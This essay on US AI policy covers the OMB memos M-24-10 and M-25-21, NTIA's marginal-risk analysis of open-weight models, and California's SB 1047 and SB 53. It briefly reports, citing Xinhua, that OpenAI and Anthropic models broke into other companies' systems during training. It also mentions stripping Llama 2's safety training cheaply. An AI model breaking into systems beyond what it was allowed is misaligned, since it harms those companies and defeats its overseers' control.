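5. Consult the people affected. Asking suspected fraudsters for advice is impractical, so the agency may consult a representative group of claimants instead.
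6. Train the staff who use the scores, monitor the system once it is running, and repeat the review and the tests at least once a year.
7. Tell claimants when the system has led to a decision against them, and how to appeal. Where practicable, a human then reconsiders the case.

People affected by rights-impacting AI could also usually opt out and deal with a human from the start. OMB exempted systems used only to combat fraud, presumably because people committing fraud would opt out.

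Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency then had to publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as law and policy allowed.

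The memo did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, warned that exceptions for sensitive law-enforcement information could undermine the memo. The group also objected that state agencies were exempt even when they received federal money. States run much of the American benefits system, including Medicaid and unemployment insurance, and a state that bought the same fraud detector would not have had to give claimants any of the protections in M-24-10.

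### How much came from the scholars?

Parts of M-24-10 repeat the Blueprint almost word for word. Both documents call for tests that follow "domain-specific best practices, when available" and that "mirror as closely as possible" the conditions in which the system will operate. M-24-10's definition of rights-impacting AI also has the same three parts as the Blueprint's stated scope: civil rights, equal opportunities and access to services. The Blueprint came first, Biden's order cited it, and OMB recommended it to agencies in the memo itself. Together with the shared wording, this is very strong evidence that the Blueprint influenced the memo.

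Friedler did not have to persuade the government from outside, because she helped write the Blueprint as an official and also contributed to the memo. The government's use of her words is therefore weaker evidence of outside persuasion than it would usually be. Biden had made equity a task for the whole government on his first day in office, as White House OSTP noted when presenting the Blueprint, and a president with other aims would have hired other people.

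OMB would have issued some kind of memo even without the scholars. Congress had required guidance on federal AI in a 2020 law and repeated the requirement in 2022. President Trump had signed an order with nine principles for government AI in December 2020, and Biden never revoked it.

OMB's memo specified which effects on people agencies had to guard against, as the Blueprint had done. OMB could instead have relied on the NIST framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Friedler and Selbst observe that an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk can follow that framework while doing little or nothing. OMB's choice is the best evidence that the scholars changed a decision as well as its wording.

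### What the Trump administration kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty for frontier models. Three days later, the White House (2025) ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise memo M-24-10. Cancelling the memo would have left OMB without the guidance that Congress required.

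On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which is about a third shorter. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, "high-impact AI", with a single set of duties.

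| Duty in M-24-10 | Equivalent in M-25-21 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI that fails the minimum practices | The same, but small, temporary pilots are exempt | Kept, with an exemption |
| Write an impact assessment | The same, in less detail | Kept |
| Test the system before use | The same, in less detail | Kept |
| Get an independent review | The same | Kept |
| Train the people who use the system | The same | Kept |
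| Provide human oversight of important decisions | The same | Kept |
| Offer human reconsideration and appeal | The same, "when appropriate" | Kept |
| Review the system at least once a year | Periodic human review, "where feasible" | Weakened |
| List AI uses publicly and notify people who deal with them | The public list only | Weakened |
| Compare performance across demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities | Look for possible violations of civil-rights law and mitigate them | Weakened |
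| Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | None | Dropped |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | None, except in pilots where possible | Dropped |

Most of the duties OMB kept concern agencies' internal procedures. It dropped two that gave individuals something they could use, and it weakened the rules on discrimination. Friedler and Selbst found that the words "equity" and "bias" had disappeared. The Blueprint had covered systems that affect "equitable access to education, housing, credit, employment, and other programs". OMB's 2025 definition has nearly the same list but adds insurance and omits "equitable".

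The disability agency would still have to test its fraud detector, write an assessment and offer an appeal, because fraud detection is still on the list of presumed high-impact uses. But it would no longer have to compare error rates across racial groups. If it compared them anyway and found the gap between 2% and 6%, its lawyers might conclude that the gap was legal, because in April 2025 Trump rejected the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. The agency would also not have to tell a claimant wrongly accused of fraud that AI was involved.

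The agency would also find it easier to argue that the rules did not apply. Under M-24-10, OMB presumed that a listed use was rights-impacting if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, but under M-25-21 the presumption applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision. An agency whose investigators consider the fraud score alongside other evidence could say that the score is not a principal basis. OMB's 2025 list also includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs, yet in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

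The survival of so much of M-24-10 does not mean that the ethics researchers had persuaded the new administration, which issued an order against "woke AI" a few months later. In M-25-21 OMB cites Trump's 2020 order as the source of its principles, and the body of the memo never mentions the Blueprint. Friedler and Selbst say so much survived because agencies need something between broad principles and daily routine, and because writing a memo from scratch would have taken a lot of work. Some of the same people were also involved, including Lynne Parker, who presented the 2025 memos for OSTP and had worked on AI there under both Trump and Biden. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, called the new policy a "refinement and iteration of what was already in place" in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*.

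The scholars' text probably survived because editing it was easier than replacing it. Once officials have built forms, job titles and deadlines around a text, their successors have a reason to keep it even if they dislike its purpose. This is still a kind of policy influence that outsiders who only testify or write open letters rarely have.

### Did agencies comply?

Agencies were bad at describing their AI before either memo existed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' lists of AI uses for 2022 and found only five comprehensive.

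The first lists of AI uses under M-24-10 were due after the 2024 election. Friedler and Selbst compare two departments with similar numbers. Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses, 145 of them rights- or safety-impacting, and had extensions for almost all of those 145. The assessments it did complete were thorough. In the one for a system that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide, staff wrote that clinicians might rely too heavily on its score, that bias could misdirect care, and that its performance was getting worse.

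The Justice Department reported 240 uses, 140 of them in the two categories, and took no extensions. But it entered "None" as the key risk for every system in use that it had to assess. These included ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with a record of false alarms, and biometric systems, some of which are known to make more mistakes with certain groups. Justice would have seemed the more careful of the two if judged only by missed deadlines.

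ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that 56 agencies disclosed 3,611 AI uses for 2025. The agencies classified 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). For 2024, the CIO Council's *AI in Action* put the share that could affect rights or safety at about 13%, so merging the rights and safety categories does not seem to have removed many systems from scrutiny.

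The comparison is rough because agencies classify their own systems and, FedScoop reported, differ widely in what they disclose as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 systems that agencies recorded as presumed high-impact but then ruled out, about one for every four they kept in the category.

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to document their compliance, 16 months after Biden's deadline. Before the new deadline, the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact AI uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The Justice Department said work on all the requirements was under way.

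Auditors and outside critics were still finding gaps after the deadline. According to a September report, the Internal Revenue Service was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026)). The same month, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and a better way to classify high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). OMB had first required such boards at major agencies in 2024.

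The Department of Homeland Security is a more serious case because its immigration agency, ICE, can detain people. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI. If an agency leaves a system off its public list, outsiders have little chance of checking whether the agency follows the other rules for that system.

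Friedler and Selbst expect compliance to depend on public pressure and on whether each administration enforces its own rules. It also depends on having the staff to carry out the duties that OMB kept, which include human oversight. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what the AI does (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

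## Did research on marginal risk decide US policy on open-weight models?

The ethics researchers had shaped how federal agencies used AI. In his 2023 executive order, Biden also asked the Commerce Department to consider whether the government should stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. The job fell to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy.

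A company that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use the model or cut off those who abuse it, as it could if it only sold access. It also can't recall the copies or stop people from retraining them. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The order covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do dangerous tasks well, or that someone could easily modify to do them. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. NTIA opened a public consultation in February 2024, received 332 comments, held two public events and reported to the president in July.

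### Six steps

NTIA based its answer on the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provided the most detailed method for measuring it. Its 25 authors included Narayanan and Nelson. Most worked at universities or non-profits, but a few worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

In their paper, marginal risk covers only the added danger from intentional misuse. An open model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if Wikipedia has the same information. Their method has six steps, which they adapted from computer security. One of their own examples is the use of AI to search for flaws in software:

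1. Identify the threat. Analysts say what the misuse is, how people would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. In this case the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Sophisticated attackers already automate the search, and some of the tools are free.
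3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their defences so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also run the same search tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Closed models were not clearly safer, because a company cannot easily tell whether a customer looking for a flaw wants to fix it or exploit it. Given the same faulty code, ChatGPT and the open Llama 2 both found the problem.
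5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Language models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that more capable models will not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

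The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low, but it reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 before open image models were common. But users could adapt an open model to depict a specific person, and others could then use the adapted version without any expertise. Because some of these models run on a phone, the paper found that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. It recommended cracking down on the images and on models built specifically to make them.

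### What earlier studies had left out

The paper also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step. Four, on phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence about marginal risk. The remaining two, on voice-cloning scams and fake intimate images, had some.

The biological study examined whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic viruses. It described the threat clearly, but it did not compare the model's help with what people could find online, and it left out existing defences such as controls on buying the raw materials. Two studies from 2024, one by the RAND Corporation, did compare language models with the internet and found that the models gave no significant advantage in finding the information.

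Kapoor and colleagues wrote in their review that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it cannot show by itself that open models make society less safe. They also left out scenarios in which AI takes over, which they called speculative. Their method therefore covers only the part of catastrophic AI risk that comes from people misusing a model.

### From workshop to government report

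The argument had been public for some time before NTIA reported. The researchers discussed the paper at two workshops, one at Stanford and one held jointly by Princeton and Stanford. In December 2023 Bommasani, Kapoor, Narayanan and others published a policy brief that urged governments to think about marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, presents the six steps as a response to that brief. NTIA published its request for comments on February 26, 2024, and the paper is dated the next day. Bommasani and others then sent NTIA a comment asking it to consider marginal risk.

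The final report drew on this work throughout. At least nine of its endnotes cite the paper, one of them through another organisation's comment. Other endnotes cite earlier work by Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan, including the December brief. NTIA quoted the paper twice in the main text, once for its definition of marginal risk and once for the point that developers of open models usually cannot learn from how people use them, which is a drawback of such models.

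NTIA changed the concept in ways that mattered, however.

| | Kapoor and colleagues | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Added risk from intentional misuse | Added risks and benefits, including bias and weak oversight |
| Main comparison | Closed models or older technologies | Closed models, older technologies and smaller AI models |
| Open models already released | One possible baseline among others | Part of the baseline when the policy would restrict release |

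The last row shows the biggest change. A ban on publishing weights cannot recall models people have already downloaded, so NTIA reasoned that officials considering a ban should count only the risk future models would add. That reasoning makes sense for a single decision but causes problems over a series of decisions.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor open models and leave developers free to publish them for now. NTIA (2024) was more favorable to open models in the fact sheet issued with the report, where it described the recommendations as supporting wide access to the key components of powerful models.

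The report also set out how the policy could change. Officials would choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and consider acting if a threshold was crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could then ban publication of some weights, require licences, or take measures that don't target models, such as restricting dangerous materials. As a template, NTIA said that if a language model enabled someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

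This plan needed people to carry it out, but NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### Who else wanted open weights?

Even without the paper, NTIA would probably have recommended against restrictions. NTIA quoted 17 comments in favour of looking at marginal risk, from nearly every side. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, the US Chamber of Commerce, Mozilla and a working group on AI policy that Nelson convened all supported the approach. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, urged NTIA to focus on defining the marginal risks of more open systems. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which worries about engineered pandemics, cited Kapoor.

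The support was less independent than it might seem from the number of supporters. Employees of Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology had helped write the paper, and all three organisations then recommended its approach to NTIA. The researchers' idea may have reached the agency this way, but Meta also had its own reasons to argue for openness. It published open models and would have opposed restrictions however academics framed the argument.

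Concerns about competition supported the same conclusion. NTIA worried that a few companies could dominate AI because training a model costs so much. It noted that Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in a single year, while the planners of a national AI research resource had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA doubted that open weights would do much for competition among the most advanced models, but thought they would help smaller companies that build products on them.

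NTIA also had foreign policy and legal reasons for its advice. It thought open American models could spread American influence and make other countries less reliant on rivals' models, though it warned that those rivals could use American weights for military purposes. Restrictions would do little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech. NTIA also presented its advice as part of a long US tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology.

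The best test of the paper's influence is the case where its method found a high risk. NTIA agreed that open models had increased the marginal risk of fake sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and cited the paper in support, but still did not recommend restricting weights. One reason is that the order did not cover the small models people used to make this material. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 860 million parameters, while NTIA was studying models with at least 10 billion. The decision also fits the paper's advice to target the images and the specialised models. But NTIA recommended leaving weights unrestricted both where the marginal risk was uncertain and where it was clearly higher.

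The researchers therefore had a very strong influence on the text but probably little on the decision. They gave NTIA a definition of marginal risk, an interpretation of the evidence and a respectable reason to wait. Without them, NTIA would have had to defend the same policy on grounds of competition and innovation, and might have been less specific about what would lead it to change the policy. Groups that favoured openness welcomed the result. The Open Technology Institute praised the focus on marginal risk in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy*, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, reported that NTIA had found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

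### Objections to marginal risk

The main problem with marginal risk is that the baseline can rise with every release. Suppose each new open model increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 5%, and the government will act only if a model adds 10%. If officials compare each model with the one before, they never act, even though the number has doubled after 15 releases. If they instead compare each model with the situation before the first release, the second model crosses the threshold.

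Kapoor and colleagues partly answer the objection, because their method doesn't require the latest open model as the baseline. They allow comparisons with the status quo, a more restricted release, or a hypothetical situation, and they expect marginal risk to change as models and defences improve. An analyst could therefore fix the baseline at an early date. NTIA's version is more exposed to the objection, since it made earlier open models part of the baseline for any ban. NTIA added that equally unsafe systems already on the market do not make it wise to release another, but it did not say how officials should add up a series of small increases in risk.

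Another objection is that release is permanent. Waiting for evidence loses nothing if the model turns out to be safe, but if it turns out to be dangerous, the government cannot undo the release. A mistaken ban is harmful but can be reversed. This is a reason to demand less proof before restricting a model than before, say, adding a warning label.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" lists the inability to withdraw a model after release among the distinctive properties of open weights. It also says its method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because the method cannot weigh risks against benefits and does not address unforeseen dangers. A government that based release decisions on the method alone would be going beyond what the paper says it can do.

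NTIA's more practical answer was that officials could test closed models, which usually reach a new capability first, and use the results as a warning about open ones. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length. Unlearn.AI, a company, put it at six months to a year, the Center for AI Policy at about a year and a half, and Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. The plan works only if someone tests the closed models in time and the government can pass and enforce a rule within that period, and Congress has rarely regulated a technology in six months.

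OpenAI, which then kept the weights of its leading models private, told NTIA that doing so had let it act against misuse. With Microsoft's help, it had detected state-backed hackers using its models and cut them off, which it could not have done if the weights had been public. NTIA replied that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. That was a fair point about 2024, but as open models improve, hackers who lose access to a closed model have more reason to switch to an open one.

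The researchers mostly avoided another mistake that critics could accuse them of, treating missing evidence as evidence of safety. In the paper, they said that current research was insufficient and asked governments to fund more of it. NTIA was less consistent. It wrote in one passage that the marginal risk of biological and chemical weapons remained unclear, but said without qualification in another that no current model gave more help with these weapons than information on the internet. The studies behind such a claim had tested only some of the models available.

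A stronger form of this complaint is about who has to prove what. The paper called for governments to show "sufficient justification" before imposing heavy burdens on open developers, but it did not hold the benefits of openness to the same standard. It described many of the economic benefits as theoretical and acknowledged that their size was "largely undocumented". If neither the risks nor the benefits are well measured, the policy depends mostly on the default, which in this case was that companies could publish. The researchers could reply that a free society usually asks the person proposing a ban to justify it. That principle is reasonable, but adopting it is a political choice that research on marginal risk cannot settle.

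### From monitoring to exemption

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but he moved further in the direction NTIA had recommended. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models and left decisions about release to developers. It assigned NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt them. The White House argued that open models were useful to start-ups and researchers and could make American technology a global standard. These were among the benefits NTIA had listed in 2024, but they were also standard industry arguments and drew little on the six steps.

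The administration continued to favour open weights as it became more worried about dangerous models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, and on August 4 officials presented companies with a framework for this testing. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the framework calls for voluntary testing only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It exempts open models from American companies such as Nvidia, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The government could still ask to test an open model later if its abilities improved sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026).

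Some of this fits the marginal-risk approach. NTIA had recommended testing the most capable closed models first, to give warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. But a blanket exemption does not assess each threat separately. An open model with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be harder to control than a closed one, and the six steps would require analysts to examine it closely before release. Testing it after release would be too late to stop people copying it.

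None of these reports credits Kapoor or his colleagues. Ramkumar describes an administration that wants safe AI without slowing innovation, and that aim would explain the exemption without any influence from them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that the White House had still not published the framework in mid-October and that it was still unclear which models it covers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework uses the researchers' wording.

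The administration's enthusiasm for open-weight AI also has limits. In August 2026 the White House left it off a list of 15 technologies it considers critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). Export controls also remain an option. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

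The clearest evidence of misuse still concerns sexual images, including images of children. Investigators have traced much of this material to open models. The evidence on hacking was weaker when NTIA reported. NTIA cited signs that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details, but thought the added risk was uncertain and probably differed by type of attack. The case against open models over biological weapons rested on what future models might do.

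Xinhua reported that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. These incidents weaken the 2024 analysis of software flaws, which assumed that better models would not greatly help attackers. They are not evidence that open weights had caused harm, because the models were closed and no user had misused them. But if the estimates commenters gave NTIA still hold, open models will have similar abilities between early 2027 and early 2028.

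## Did Fei-Fei Li change California's AI law?

Fei-Fei Li probably had little effect on the veto of California's AI bill SB 1047 and a larger effect on the law that followed, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Many open-source developers feared the bill, and Li attacked it in *Fortune* in August. The legislature passed it a month after NTIA advised Biden to leave open-weight models alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and on the same day he named Li as one of three experts who would help him find an alternative. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that drew on their report.

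### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of the new version if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

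The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Legislators excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk.

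Developers of covered models had four main sets of duties:

1. Before training, they had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan with sensitive details removed.
2. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
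3. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. From 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers.

The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million, not counting damages. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

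The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill. People who feared catastrophe had reached legislators early. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* traces part of the bill's origin to a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator.

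### Checking Li and Ng against the bill

Li's best-known objection was to the "kill switch". She wrote in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024) that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that someone could delete it. The final bill did not create that danger, because the shutdown duty applied to training runs and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", not to copies that other people had downloaded. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists this limit among the changes that reflected open-source developers' concerns. The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model.

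Li also wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse, and that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. The bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few budding coders spend that much. Misuse by a stranger would not have been enough to make a developer liable, because the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers only had to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms, not foresee every use.

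The bill still posed a problem for open models. It required developers to consider what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. Nobody knew what "reasonable care" would require if a future open model could help someone make a biological weapon and its developer could not stop users from retraining it. Meta might have stopped publishing its models, which would have hurt the start-ups and students who relied on them. Li would have had a better case if she had made this argument instead of the one about deleted programs.

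Li's concern for universities depended on the same indirect effect. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that the bill would cover them if public investment grew. For that to happen, a university would have to spend over $100 million on a single model. She called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute, which Wiener had included in the bill for that purpose.

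Li was right that the bill did not deal with bias or deepfakes. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice conceded the point about deepfakes but argued that the state needed separate laws for present and future harms. California was already writing some of these laws. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, including ones on deepfakes and the labelling of AI content.

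Ng published his objections on August 29, after the Assembly had passed the bill, in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024). He again used the example of an electric motor, arguing that its maker can't guarantee nobody will put it in a bomb. The bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee. Ng's complaint that the requirements were ambiguous was stronger. A court would have had to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk in a field with few agreed tests, and companies would have hired lawyers long before any ruling. He also admitted that amendments had made the bill "less bad", for example by removing criminal penalties for perjury.

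### From *Fortune* to Congress

Li's article appeared on August 6, 2024. The next day Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter that made many of the same points. She wrote that kill switches would "decimate" the businesses that grow up around AI models, and that the bill neglected discrimination and deepfakes in favour of hypothetical risks (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

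But Lofgren did not cite Li. She cited the paper on marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues for her claim that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and NTIA's report to support not restricting open models. A day is also little time to write a detailed letter with footnotes. Lofgren and Li may both have taken the kill-switch argument from the bill's opponents, who had been making their case for months. Wiener disputed several of Lofgren's claims on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

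Li's article was more useful to people who wanted an authority to quote. By August 9 the California Chamber of Commerce was using it alongside Lofgren's letter in its own campaign (CalChamber 2024). On August 15 Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Their letter "prominently cited" Li's article, Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". According to Lovely, her statement said Li was "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher".

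That statement is the best evidence of Li's influence before the veto, because Pelosi named her. But Pelosi had other reasons to oppose the bill. She represented San Francisco, home to many AI companies, and Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener was interested in her seat and might run against her daughter for it. Li may have given Pelosi a respectable reason for a position she already favoured.

The legislators drew on other skeptics as well. On August 19, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly about the amended bill. They cited Bender's testimony to Congress, a paper by Raji and Roel Dobbe on problems in AI safety, and Mozilla's joint statement on openness, but not Li. Bender had asked Congress for substantial new legislation, but the two members of Congress used her testimony against a state bill that would have restrained the largest AI companies. They credited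 their committee's staff with much of the analysis and said they supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

If Li had persuaded Newsom, his veto message would probably contain her main arguments. The two texts overlap only in part.

| Li's objection | What Newsom wrote in the veto message |
|---|---|
| Liability for misuse would make developers defensive | Nothing |
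| A kill switch would devastate open source | Nothing about shutdown or open models |
| Academic research would suffer | Nothing, except praise for the state's research institutions |
| Cost and computing power are an arbitrary threshold | Size is a poor guide to risk, and small models may be as dangerous as large ones |
| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes | Other bills address deepfakes and misinformation, while this one ignores where AI is used |
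| The bill would harm innovation | It might curtail innovation |

Even where Newsom and Li agreed about the threshold, they drew different conclusions. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law for the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones went unregulated. That is a reason to regulate more models, but Li thought the bill already went too far. Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored whether AI was used in "high-risk environments" is closer to Ng's view that legislators should regulate applications. But many other people held that view, and the EU had already based a law on it.

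Newsom's wording is closest to Lofgren's. Her letter of August 7 supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom's veto message uses the same words to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Lofgren also wrote that the science of AI safety was "in its infancy", and Newsom wrote the same of the technology, though that phrase is common. His insistence on "empirical evidence and science" also fits her complaint that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis. If outside experts influenced the message through Lofgren, the influence more likely came from the research on marginal risk that she cited than from Li's article.

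Newsom rejected the bill but accepted much of the reasoning behind it. Unlike Ng, he did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe. He wrote that California should not wait for a major disaster before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Other pressures on Newsom would probably have been enough to bring about the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter warning that its vague language could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), trade and advocacy groups argued that the bill's basic fault was regulating model development instead of misuse. Garrison Lovely wrote in a Guardian opinion piece that Andreessen Horowitz had hired lobbyists with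 close ties to Newsom.

Newsom had also long feared driving technology companies away. In September he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and a close friend, that California dominated AI and that he did not want to "lose that competitiveness", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). He had used a similar argument against restrictions on self-driving trucks.

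Newsom also faced pressure to sign. The legislature had passed the bill comfortably, and Gandhi cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported it. Bengio replied to Li in Fortune, calling the bill "a positive and reasonable step". A veto therefore carried some political risk, which opposition from House Democrats reduced. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) counts them among the groups that helped to defeat the bill. Li made their opposition look more scholarly and less like a favour to industry. Newsom would very likely have vetoed the bill even without her.

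Li also had a connection to one of the bill's opponents, Andreessen Horowitz, which had backed her start-up, World Labs. Fortune reported on the day of the veto that World Labs had raised $230 million. The author note on Li's August article did not mention the company. Lovely accused her of repeating Andreessen Horowitz's misleading claims. Readers, including members of Congress, should have known about this interest, though it does not make her arguments wrong, and she had supported open research long before she founded World Labs.

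### A report that took catastrophe seriously

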